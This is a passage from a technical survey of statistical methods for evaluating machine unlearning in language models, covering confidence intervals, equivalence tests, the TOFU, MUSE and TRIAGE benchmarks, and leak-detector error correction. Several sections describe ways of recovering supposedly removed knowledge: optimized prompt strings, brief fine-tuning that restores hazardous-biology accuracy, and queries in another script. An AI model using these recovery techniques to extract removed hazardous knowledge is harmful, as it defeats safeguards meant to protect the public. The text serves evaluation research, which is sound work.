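Even without bias, the choice of part can vary a great deal. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied automated circuit discovery, which scores a model's connections by their effect on a task and keeps the most important. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples of the input data, using three language tasks and three small models. On average, 56% of the connections that appeared in at least one of two circuits appeared in both. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about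 72% of their connections.

The effects of single connections also varied across inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly, and often more than the mean when they used a popular fast approximation. With a standard deviation of half the mean, an average over 100 inputs would have a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But when many connections score close to the cutoff, small errors can change which ones are included in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 redraws, and tentatively suggest 80% as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

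A tester who wants to know the effect of disabling ten particular heads can treat those heads as fixed and leave the variation from selecting them out of the confidence interval. To make a claim about the method that found the heads, the tester has to include that variation by repeating the selection in every redraw of the secrets. The tester also has to draw the selection secrets and the test secrets separately, so that no secret ends up in both.

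Prompt wording can change which parts of a model are selected even more than new data does. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that the circuits they identified for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. Ablating a part chosen with one template may therefore do little to reduce leakage under another.

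Comparisons between ablations should also measure the effect at the same tokens. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. Researchers usually disable a feature at the token where it is most active, but that token depends on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting point on each of two language models. Differences between the autoencoders on individual features accounted for 7.6% and 11.9% of the variance in measured effects. When Noël measured all six at the same tokens, these shares fell to 0% and 2.4%.

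### Why the proportion removed is unstable

A tester might prefer to report the proportion of leakage removed, which is 1 − after/before. In the case with 20 secrets, it is 1 − 20/60, or 67%. This measure is unreliable when the initial leakage was low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number.

Suppose that only two of the 20 secrets leaked before unlearning, one in eight of its ten answers and the other in four. Afterwards the first never leaks and the second still leaks four times. Overall leakage has fallen from 6% to 2%, so the proportion removed is again 67%. But a bootstrap over secrets gives wildly different answers:

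| Leaking secrets in the redraw | Share of redraws | Proportion removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12% | undefined |
| Only the first | 24% | 100% |
| Only the second | 24% | 0% |
| Both | 40% | in between |

The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0% to 100%, even after excluding the redraws where the ratio can't be calculated. The difference of 4 points is also uncertain, with a t interval of −4 to 12, but it can be calculated for every redraw and makes it clear that the effect is small. If a report gives both rates and the difference, readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

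Ratios cause similar problems in ablation research. Circuits are often scored by how far the ratio of the circuit's effect to the full model's effect is from 1. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores on single inputs often came from this definition rather than from a bad circuit. Noël reports that dividing an effect by the size of the intervention can reverse the sign of a comparison.

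Dropping the secrets that did not leak before unlearning can exaggerate the reduction in leakage. Suppose each secret leaks in half of a model's sampled answers, and the tester keeps only those that leaked in the first answer. Their leakage rate before unlearning is then 100% by construction. A second answer from the unchanged model would give a rate of about 50%, so half the leakage would seem to have disappeared without any unlearning. The tester can avoid this by selecting secrets with one set of answers and measuring the rate before unlearning with another.

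### Showing equivalence to a retrained reference

Testers often want to know whether an unlearned model leaks more than a retrained reference. Suppose that, on the same 20 secrets, the unlearned model leaks 20% of the time and the reference 12%, and the per-secret differences again have a standard deviation of 35 points. The average difference is 8 points, with a 95% interval of −8 to 24. This difference is not statistically significant, but the unlearned model could still leak up to 24 points more than the reference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a small enough test will not detect any difference. TOFU's forgetting score, a p-value for such a difference, has this weakness too.

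An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The tester first states a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one against −δ and one against +δ, and both must succeed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows that with 5% tests this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −δ and δ.

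In the example, the 90% interval is −6 to 22 points, so the result fails with a margin of 5 points and would also fail with 20. If the unlearned model is allowed to leak less than the reference, only the upper end has to be below the margin.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. Even if the two models leaked equally on average, the tester would need about 420 secrets for an 80% chance of showing equivalence with a margin of 5 points, or about 105 with a margin of 10.

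The same is true of training runs. Knopov and Shvai reanalyzed an experiment that compared two methods of training image models, with two runs each. The methods differed by less than 0.006 on a score from 0 to 1, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show that they were equivalent. Simulations based on the variation between those runs showed that two runs per method would pass the test only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would require 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

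Failing an equivalence test does not prove that two models differ. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compared unlearned models with the original ones on retained text, using similarity scores from 0 to 1 and an equivalence margin of 0.1. None of the comparisons passed, and the paper concludes that unlearning did not restore the original behavior. That is plausible for a score that dropped from 0.98 to 0.79. But another fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, well within the margin, and the small sample may have left too much uncertainty to show equivalence.

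The margin also needs a justification. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* defines equivalence as a distance of at most ε, so the user must choose ε. For leakage, the margin should depend on how much extra leakage would be harmful, not on how small a difference the experiment could detect.

It also matters which models the test compares. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, compared three versions of an unlearning method for image classifiers, which updated either the weights that seemed most relevant to the forgotten class, a random set of the same size, or all the weights. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the three versions were equivalent in how much of the forgotten class someone could recover from the model's internal representations.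 But all three were about 52 points above the retrained reference, so their equivalence to each other was not evidence of removal.

### When there is only one reference

A retrained reference is itself one draw from a random procedure. If a team compares M unlearned models with K references, and the model averages have variances σ_U² and σ_R², the difference in leakage on a fixed list of secrets has variance

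$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\sigma_U^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{K}$$

plus a part for prompts and answers. Suppose both standard deviations are 4 points. With four unlearned models and one reference, the standard error is 4.5 points, and with four of each it is 2.8. Unlearning more models can't bring it below 4 points while there is only one reference. A single reference also gives no estimate of σ_R, so the team would have to borrow one from earlier work or assume that references vary as much as the unlearned models do.

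Reference models retrained without the forget set can differ noticeably from each other. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) used a sensitive statistical test to compare a reference with other models retrained on the same retained data. The test distinguished the reference from a model trained with a different batch size and from one trained for half as many steps. With enough data, a test for any difference at all will therefore reject models that have no knowledge of the forget set to remove.

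The paper instead proposes asking whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. This avoids the false alarms, but it is a weak standard for leakage. If the original model leaks 60% of the time, the retrained model 10% and the unlearned model 30%, the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model but still leaks three times as often as it does.

### Comparing several methods

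Each additional method tested raises the probability of getting at least one significant result by chance. If a team compares eight ineffective methods with the original model at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, at least one method will look effective 34% of the time. Comparing every pair among nine methods takes 36 tests.

With eight comparisons, the Bonferroni correction tests each at a threshold of 0.05/8, or about 0.6%. In the case with 20 secrets, it widens the interval from 40 ± 16 points to 40 ± 24. Holm's method gives the same protection and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results instead of the chance of any false finding.

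The number of tests should include other choices that could have produced a favorable result, such as the choice of detector. The paper on graph-guided unlearning used six detectors on its 736 new questions. The original detector's p-value of 0.019 would not pass a Bonferroni threshold of 0.008 for six tests, but the much smaller p-values from two other detectors would.

Choosing the method with the lowest measured leakage tends to exaggerate its estimated effect (the winner's curse), and correcting the p-values does not remove this bias. If eight methods are equally good and each measured leakage rate has an independent standard error of 5 points, the lowest rate will be about 7 points too low on average. A team that picks the best of eight methods should measure that method's leakage again on secrets not used in the choice.

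## How published unlearning benchmarks report uncertainty

TOFU (Maini et al.) scores forgetting with a p-value called forget quality. The p-value comes from a test comparing the unlearned model with a single retrained reference model on every question in the forget set, and a higher value counts as better forgetting. Other benchmarks report averages with intervals that account for only some sources of variation.

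### How TOFU computes forget quality

The calculation starts with a truth ratio for each question. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form. For Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one wrong answer replaces the genre with romance. The test uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have made the exact training sentence unusually likely. The truth ratio divides the average probability of the wrong answers by the probability of the right one:

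$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(r \mid q)^{1/|r|}}$$

Here q is the question, r is the right answer, the w's are the wrong ones, and |r| is the number of tokens in r. The exponents turn the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long answers don't score lower just because they are long. If a typical token has a probability of 0.6 in the right answer and 0.3 in the wrong ones, R is 0.5. R tends to be lower for a model that knows the fact than for one that never saw it.

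The tester computes R for all n questions, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. Let F_U(x) and F_R(x) be the shares of questions on which the two models have a truth ratio of x or less. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap between these two curves and converts it into a p-value:

$$D = \max_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|, \qquad p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two lists of ratios were independent random draws from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues treat a value below 0.05 as a sign that the unlearned model still differs from the reference.

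Because n is in the exponent, the same gap gives very different scores on TOFU's three forget sets:

| Authors to forget | Questions | p for a gap of 0.2 | Largest gap that passes | Facts the model could still know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 12 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.135 | 27 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.095 | 38 |

A gap of 0.2 looks like successful forgetting with 40 questions but is a clear failure with 200. The last column assumes that the unlearned model matches the reference on every question except those testing facts it retains. With n questions, each retained fact can then widen the gap by at most 1/n, so a model that perfectly retains 12 of 40 facts can pass.

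This happened with real models in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026). The method suppresses knowledge by changing a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. On Llama-3.2-1B, its forget quality was 0.77 with 40 questions and 0.0014 with 200. These p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.15 and 0.19, so the models differed only slightly more on the larger set. Even if the gap had stayed at 0.15, the p-value with 200 questions would have been 0.02, low enough to fail the test. Turani and colleagues point out that the larger sample makes the test more powerful.

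The gap is also hard to interpret with few questions. Two lists drawn from the same distribution would differ by about 0.18 on average with 40 questions and 0.08 with 200. A measured gap of 0.15 on 40 questions is therefore weak evidence about whether the true gap is zero or 0.19.

A method can still score badly on a small forget set, where the test is weakest. In the original TOFU experiments, no method passed with 40 questions, and forget quality for Llama-2-7B never exceeded 0.01, which requires a gap of at least 0.36. Some models did pass with 200 questions, but they had also received about five times as many weight updates, because each method made five passes over the forget set regardless of its size. The models that passed on the larger sets had become unusable.

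Badly damaged models can pass because the test covers only the forget set. One method in the comparison by Turani and colleagues scored 0.58 on Llama-3.2-3B while producing largely incoherent text. Maini and colleagues guard against this by plotting forget quality against model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores on other questions, which falls close to zero if any one of the scores does.

### Shared questions and shared authors

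The test assumes that the two lists of truth ratios are independent, but both models answer the same questions. If a wrong answer to some question sounds plausible, that question's truth ratio will be high in both models. The two curves then move together, and the gap between them is smaller than it would be if the models answered separate sets of questions. This makes the p-value too high, which favors the unlearned model.

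Results in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) may show this effect. The method leaves the model frozen and adjusts its token probabilities with a small classifier. With ten authors to forget, its forget quality averaged 0.914 over five trials. If the test's assumptions held and forgetting were perfect, five independent p-values would average 0.914 or more only about once in 8,000 attempts. Shared questions are one likely reason for the high average. Another is that Block and colleagues chose each method's settings mainly for high forget quality, which favors lucky results.

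The test also assumes that the questions are independent, but the 20 questions about each author form a cluster. This clustering makes chance gaps larger than the formula allows for, so the p-value is too low, the opposite of the first error.

The two errors can cancel. For example, two models might be compared on the share of questions with a truth ratio below some fixed value. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their shares. If the differences between the models have an intraclass correlation of 0.05 within authors, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which brings the variance almost back to its original value. With other correlations, the p-value could be much too high or much too low.

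A permutation test can account for both kinds of dependence. The tester flips a coin for each author to decide whether to swap the two models' truth ratios on all 20 of that author's questions, then recomputes the gap. Repeating this many times shows how large the gap would be if the models were interchangeable. With ten authors there are 1,024 patterns of swaps, so the p-value can go as low as 0.2%. With two authors there are only four patterns, and two of them (swapping both or neither) leave the gap unchanged, so the p-value can't be lower than 50%. The smallest forget set therefore has too few authors to show that forgetting failed for authors of this kind, even if the failure on its 40 questions is obvious.

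### The case for the test and an alternative

Maini and colleagues have good reason to compare distributions. They want a model that nobody can distinguish from one trained without the forget set, and a low leakage rate alone does not establish that. A t-test would compare only averages, so it could miss a model that does too well on some facts and suspiciously badly on others. They prefer the truth ratio to plain probabilities because two reference models trained with different seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer, though neither was trained on the forget set. They thought the repeated runs of the 2023 NeurIPS competition would take too much computation for language models.

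These reasons support measuring the gap but not using its p-value as a score, because a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. Block and colleagues cannot compute the underlying distance for a language model, so they describe such tests as proxies that assess whether a model is distinguishable from a retrained reference. A high p-value does not show that the two models are equivalent, which would take an equivalence test. When the test uses a single reference, the p-value also does not account for the variation between seeds that Lanyon and colleagues saw on TOFU.

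*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) extended TOFU with pictures of the invented authors and dropped the p-value. The researchers had trained ten models on growing shares of their data, from 10% to all of it, and compared each model's truth ratios with those of the model trained on all the data. A good score should improve steadily as the share grows, but the p-value was the same at 10% and 20%, and it rose and fell between 60% and 80%. Two measures of distance between distributions improved more steadily. The experiment seems to have used one model for each share, so chance could explain some of the uneven movement, but the p-value is still a poor scale for comparing models.

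Dontsov and colleagues chose the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, and subtracted it from 1. This score does not automatically fall as the number of questions grows, but without an interval, readers can't tell whether a difference of 0.01 is more than noise. In their main experiment, the model scored 0.85 before any unlearning, and five of the 11 methods scored 0.84 or 0.85. With a second model, the score before unlearning was already 0.97, against 1.00 for the reference. A bootstrap that resamples whole authors would provide an interval for a claim about these two models.

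### Bootstrap intervals in *MUSE*

The benchmark *MUSE* (unrelated to the winner's curse paper of the same name) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures how closely a model's continuations of passages from the forget set match the original text, and how well the model answers questions about the forget set and about retained text. Each result is an average ROUGE-L score from 0 to 100. An appendix gives a 95% interval for every average, based on 9,999 bootstrap resamples.

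On questions about the news articles in the forget set, the retrained reference scored 33.1 (interval 26.8 to 39.5). Gradient ascent combined with further training on retained articles scored 31.0 (24.2 to 38.0). The main table lists this as a 6.3% reduction relative to the reference, but the difference of about 2 points is small compared with either interval. WHP, another method, scored 21.2 (16.0 to 26.7). Its interval ends just below where the reference's interval begins, so WHP did score lower on these questions.

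The averages are over individual questions or passages, so the bootstrap resamples those. The models stay fixed, so the interval for WHP describes one unlearned model.

The interval widths also give a rough upper limit on the number of questions. A score between 0 and 100 that averages 31 can have a standard deviation of at most 46. The interval of 24.2 to 38.0 implies a standard error of about 3.5, so there were at most (46/3.5)², or about 170 questions. GPT-4 wrote each question from a random excerpt of the articles. Some questions may share an excerpt or an article, and a bootstrap over single questions does not account for that clustering.

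Gradient ascent alone scored 0.0, with an interval of 0.0 to 0.0, the zero-width bootstrap interval that Bowyer and colleagues warned about. With 170 questions and no overlap with any reference answer, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of such questions with any overlap is still 1.7%, and it would be higher with fewer questions. The bound hardly matters here, because the model also scored 0.0 on retained articles and was useless.

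*MUSE* reports one of its measures without a confidence interval. The measure tests how well a detector can separate forget-set texts from texts the model never saw, using a score called AUC that is 0.5 for random guessing. The result is the unlearned model's AUC minus the reference model's, divided by the reference model's, and *MUSE* accepts values from −5% to 5%. On the news articles, gradient ascent got 5.2%, which the benchmark labels as unlearning too much. Even with 1,000 texts of each kind, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013, or 2.7% of the reference model's AUC of 0.47, so 5.2% is far too close to the limit to classify.

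### Three subsets of 200 texts

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures changes inside the model instead of leakage. Its main score is based on how strongly the model's prediction error on a text responds to small changes in each parameter. The paper reports the percentage shift in these sensitivities after unlearning for the forget set, for related material that the model should keep, and for general text. Ideally, the shift is large only for the forget set.

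Ataee and Triantafillou drew three random subsets of 200 samples from each collection of texts and reported the mean with a 95% interval. They applied the unlearning method RMU to Llama-3.1-8B on dangerous biology and computer security. The shift was 7.05 ± 0.32% on the forget set and 6.04 ± 1.19% on the related material. For a variant called Adaptive RMU, the shifts were 6.43 ± 0.18% and 6.62 ± 1.11%, respectively. They put the two methods in different classes because RMU's shift was larger on the forget set than on the related material and Adaptive RMU's was not.

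The intervals do not support that distinction. Combining the two errors for each method gives a difference of about 1.0 ± 1.2 for RMU and −0.2 ± 1.1 for the variant. Both ranges include zero, so either method could belong in either class. Another method, DPO, had a larger and more convincing difference, with a shift of 7.60 ± 1.88% on the forget set and 17.82 ± 2.09% on the related material.

Three subsets provide little data for estimating an interval. For gradient ascent on general text, the reported shift is 15.26 ± 16.1%, which includes negative values even though this measure can't be negative. The three subsets also come from the same collection and were tested on the same unlearned model, so their spread shows only how much the result depends on which 200 texts the researchers picked.

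Drawing subsets works poorly when the forget set has few sources. Ataee and Triantafillou also tested NPO on the Harry Potter part of *MUSE* and report shifts of 13.29% on the forget set and 0.03% on the related material, without an interval beside these figures. They describe the passages in this forget set as forming one concept, the characters and plot of a single fictional universe. The books could be cut into hundreds of passages to draw subsets from, but every subset would still concern one series. An interval from those subsets could describe the passages in these books, but not how well NPO removes knowledge of other series.

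They also compared the internal shifts with changes in the model's answers. For each of 12 methods, they took the difference between the forget set and related material on both measures. The correlation between these differences was −0.13, and they call the two measures essentially uncorrelated. Because the sampled units are the methods and there are only 12, the standard formula gives a wide 95% interval, from −0.66 to 0.48, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

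### Deleting facts from an agent's memory

Some assistants save notes about earlier conversations in an external store and look them up later. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a system deletes a fact when the user asks. The language model's weights never change, so the results concern deletion from the store, not removal of knowledge from the model. The statistical problems are similar, though, and the benchmark's design is helpful.

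The benchmark consists of 50 long, artificial dialogues with 135 requests to forget something and 1,742 test questions. Each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests. The tester asks about the same facts after both versions. A system gets no credit for forgetting a fact that it can't recall in the control version. The control version serves the same purpose as a leakage test before unlearning.

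Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with three language models, and also gave two of the models the full conversation. A system passes a request only if it deletes the right information, keeps the rest and resists attempts to extract what it deleted. No system passed more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

Requests in the same dialogue share a user, a history and a memory store, so it is safer to treat dialogues, rather than requests, as independent. If a system passes none of the 135 requests, the 95% upper bound on its pass rate is 2.2% when requests are treated as independent and 5.8% when the 50 dialogues are. For a system with two passes in different dialogues, the bounds are 4.6% and 12%. Even the higher bounds support the main conclusion that the systems usually fail.

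The results do not support a ranking of the systems. If one system passes two requests and another passes none, they differ on only two requests, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.5.

Ranking systems on a single part of the test, such as how often they still reveal the deleted fact, could be more informative. The tester could compare two systems with a paired bootstrap over the 50 dialogues. If the differences had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the 95% interval would extend about 8.5 points on either side, and systems closer together than that would be hard to rank. The result would apply to dialogues like those this benchmark's software generates, because language models wrote all 50 from the same instructions.

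### What each calculation covers

All four benchmarks treat the tested systems as fixed in the calculations below, so none of these results extends to new training runs. They differ in what varies and in how many independent units there are:

| Benchmark | Units that vary | Units held fixed | Independent units | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forget quality | Questions | The unlearned model and one reference | 2, 10 or 20 authors | Whether these two models differ detectably on questions about such authors (a p-value, with no interval) |
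| *MUSE*, bootstrap | Questions or passages | The unlearned model and the collection of texts | At most about 170 news questions, fewer if they share articles | This model's average score on similar questions about the same texts |
| TRIAGE, three subsets | Subsets of 200 texts | The original model, the unlearned model and the collection of texts | 3 subsets of one collection | How much this unlearning run changed the model's internal response to this collection |
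| Agent memory, bound of 5.8% | Whole dialogues | The memory system and its language model | 50 dialogues | How rarely this system honors requests in similar dialogues |

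## Critical studies of errors that resampling cannot detect

A confidence interval describes chance variation around the measured leakage rate, even if that rate is wrong. If a leak detector wrongly flags some clean answers, the false positives recur in the bootstrap resamples, and the interval is centered on the wrong value. Suppose a faulty detector turns a true rate of 2.3% into a measured 5%. The interval is 3.5% to 6.5% with 800 independent answers and 4.95% to 5.05% with 800,000, so more data makes the wrong result look more certain. Choosing prompts in response to earlier answers, or testing under only one batch setting, can cause the same kind of error.

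### Correcting a leak detector's mistakes

A detector's sensitivity (Se) is the share of real leaks that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of clean answers that it correctly passes. If the true leakage rate is L, the share of answers that it flags is on average

$$p = Se \cdot L + (1 - Sp)(1 - L)$$

Solving for L gives the correction:

$$L = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for tests in which a language model judges the answers.

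If the measured rate is 5% and the detector has a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate is 0.02/0.87, or 2.3%. Of the 40 flagged answers in the invented study, about 17 would be real leaks and 23 would be false alarms, and the detector would have missed about two other leaks. False alarms outnumber misses because nearly all the answers are clean. With these error rates, the measured rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 23%, as it should be after most successful unlearning.

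The correction also widens the interval. Dividing by 0.87 stretches it by 15%, and the tester has to estimate the two error rates from answers that people have labeled by hand. With n test answers, m₀ hand-labeled clean answers and m₁ hand-labeled leaks, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

$$\text{Var}(\hat{L}) \approx \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-L)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + L^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

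For the 800 answers, treated as independent, this gives:

| Hand-labeled answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, error rates known exactly | 0.9 points | 0.6% to 4.0% |
| 1,000 clean and 100 leaking | 1.1 points | 0.2% to 4.4% |
| 100 clean and 100 leaking | 2.1 points | 0% to 6.4% |

Uncertainty about specificity causes almost all of the widening. If the answers are clustered, the clustered variance replaces the first term. With the study's standard error of 3.1 points and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected standard error is 4.0 points.

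In simulations with a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90%, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except when that rate took one of a few values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Their published correction includes a small-sample adjustment that the table leaves out.

At low leakage rates, there are better ways to use hand labels than Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing them between clean and leaking answers, which here calls for about ten clean ones per leak. With 200 labels divided this way, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. Labeling 200 random test answers and ignoring the detector would reduce it to 1.1 points, and labeling all 40 flagged answers and 160 of the other 760 would reduce it to about 0.6. However, a sample of 160 unflagged answers will often contain no missed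 leaks, and the 95% upper confidence limit would then still be 12 leaks among the 760.

### When the detector's errors differ between models

In a before-and-after comparison, false alarms cancel if the detector has the same error rates for both models. The measured difference is then Se + Sp − 1 times the true one, or 87% of it in this example. But unlearning often changes the style of the answers, and the error rates may change with it. Suppose 10% of answers leak both before and after unlearning, and the sensitivity stays at 90%. Before unlearning, the detector wrongly flags 10% of the model's fluent wrong answers as leaks, and afterwards it wrongly flags only 1% of the model's refusals. Measured leakage would fall from 18% to 9.9%, although unlearning had removed nothing.

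*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case of this problem in a comparison of two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected verdicts of two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates widened these deficits to 33 and 22 points, and both intervals excluded zero. With the first judge, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value greatly magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

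Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but the intervals were about 100 points wide or more. Another method labels some of each model's own answers and adjusts the average verdict accordingly. It got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, at 14 to 15 points. Most leak detectors should do better than these judges, because checking an answer against a known secret is usually easier than grading biology answers. Fiedler recommends reporting the detector's error rates for each model, with intervals, before trusting a correction shared across models.

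Good agreement between detectors and people can be misleading. The six raters in the study by Singh and colleagues saw the judge's verdict before deciding whether it was correct, which may have inclined them to agree. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between a judge's scores and ROUGE-L over 1,280 answers from unlearned models. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since both detectors could miss the same leaks. In a small additional check, one annotator labeled answers without seeing the scores or the unlearning method. Some errors came from the judge's reading of the facts, and others from the threshold that turned its score into yes or no. To estimate the error rates fairly, a tester needs blind labels like these for a random sample of each model's answers.

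### Tests that teach the model

A test for leftover knowledge can teach the model that knowledge, which testers then count as a leak. In a common test, the tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on retained data and questions it again. In one earlier experiment, the unlearning method RMU reduced a model's accuracy on dangerous biology questions to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on only five retained examples raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Researchers usually take this kind of recovery as evidence that the knowledge was still in the model.

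Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, question that interpretation. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have already learned the answers, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly. The questions apparently share patterns that help a model guess. With ten questions per author, some of the gain could also come from related questions about the same author, unless the split kept each author's questions together.

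Prompts can also carry information. Some testers search automatically for a 100-token string that makes the unlearned model answer correctly when placed before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold roughly 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues calculate that about 1,430 bits would be enough to encode the right answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions, about the accuracy an earlier attack of this kind achieved.

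They then trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the biology test questions until it had overfitted to them, and used that copy and seven of the questions to find a string. When they gave the string to the original model, its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. With about 1,300 questions, the 95% interval for the second figure is roughly 51% to 57%, but the interval cannot show where the right answers came from. Feng and colleagues conclude that the string can inject knowledge. However, the original model had not undergone unlearning, so the string may partly have helped it use knowledge it already had. The bit count also shows only that a string could hold the answers, not that a search would find such a string.

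Testing secrets that the model never learned would separate the two explanations. The tester can write a set of secrets, train the model on a random half, make it unlearn that half, and run the same test on the whole set. If the test recovers 40% of the unlearned secrets and 30% of the others, only the difference of about 10 percentage points is evidence of remaining knowledge. This works best with random codes, because the trained secrets then contain no clues to the untrained ones. Feng and colleagues also recommend limiting how much information a test may introduce and reporting the limit.

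### Results that depend on the answer format

Feng and colleagues also object that the result depends on how the model has to answer. With an optimized string in front of the biology questions, accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model wrote its own answer. Guessing accounts for part of this gap, because it rarely helps with written answers but raises scores with letters. A model that could answer 39% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 54% with letters. The remaining difference, 39% against 26%, is large.

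The format can reverse a conclusion. Feng and colleagues also searched for short strings that would draw out the right answer to individual questions. The search succeeded less often after NPO than before unlearning when the model only had to choose among the letters, but more often when the model had to write the answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reports that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning, whereas with the optimized string it made unlearning look less successful. No standard correction can therefore convert one format's result into another's.

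Language and script matter in the same way. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. For one question about an author's genre, the average probability per token of the right answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. A bootstrap over the Latin-letter prompts would miss this difference because it would never draw the Hindi-script version. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage separately for each format, and this would also work for languages and scripts.

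### Facts that other facts reveal

Unlearning may stop a model from outputting a fact but leave enough related facts in the model for someone to work it out. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* with 200 facts that each of two language models had learned in pre-training. One was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's confidence in this fact was no longer high, but its answers still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place.

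For each removed fact, Wei and colleagues looked for chains of up to three related facts that the model still affirmed with enough confidence. A second language model rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts implied the removed one. The success score was the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning, so a score of 1 meant that nothing the model still affirmed implied the removed facts. For comparison, they computed the same score from the model's confidence in the removed fact alone.

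Related facts lowered the score by at least 20% in 33 of the 40 combinations of model, method and training setup, and by more than 30% in 27. Many of these percentages are large because the original score was close to zero. For example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 is a 74% drop. In the 12 combinations where the direct score was above 0.5, the drop ranged from 2% to 31%. SCRUB, for instance, fell from 0.959 to 0.658 on one model. Some drops were small because unlearning had also damaged the model's knowledge of neighboring facts. In one such case, the model gave the same answers as before to only 17.5% of questions about them.

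The scores measure how well a strong reasoner could infer the secret, not a leakage rate. The links can also be weak, since an architecture firm known for working with a property company did not necessarily design all of that company's buildings. A check on 50 facts found that the rating model relied only on the facts supplied, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. But the study had no reference model retrained without the removed fact. Such a model might support the same inference from the related facts, which nobody had asked to remove.

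Links also undermine the assumption that secrets are independent. Suppose 20 secrets fall into five groups of four, and one retained fact would reveal all four secrets in a group. If a test finds no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 14% if all 20 secrets are treated as independent, but 45% if only the five groups are. A tester can list the facts that support each secret and treat secrets that share a supporting fact as one cluster.

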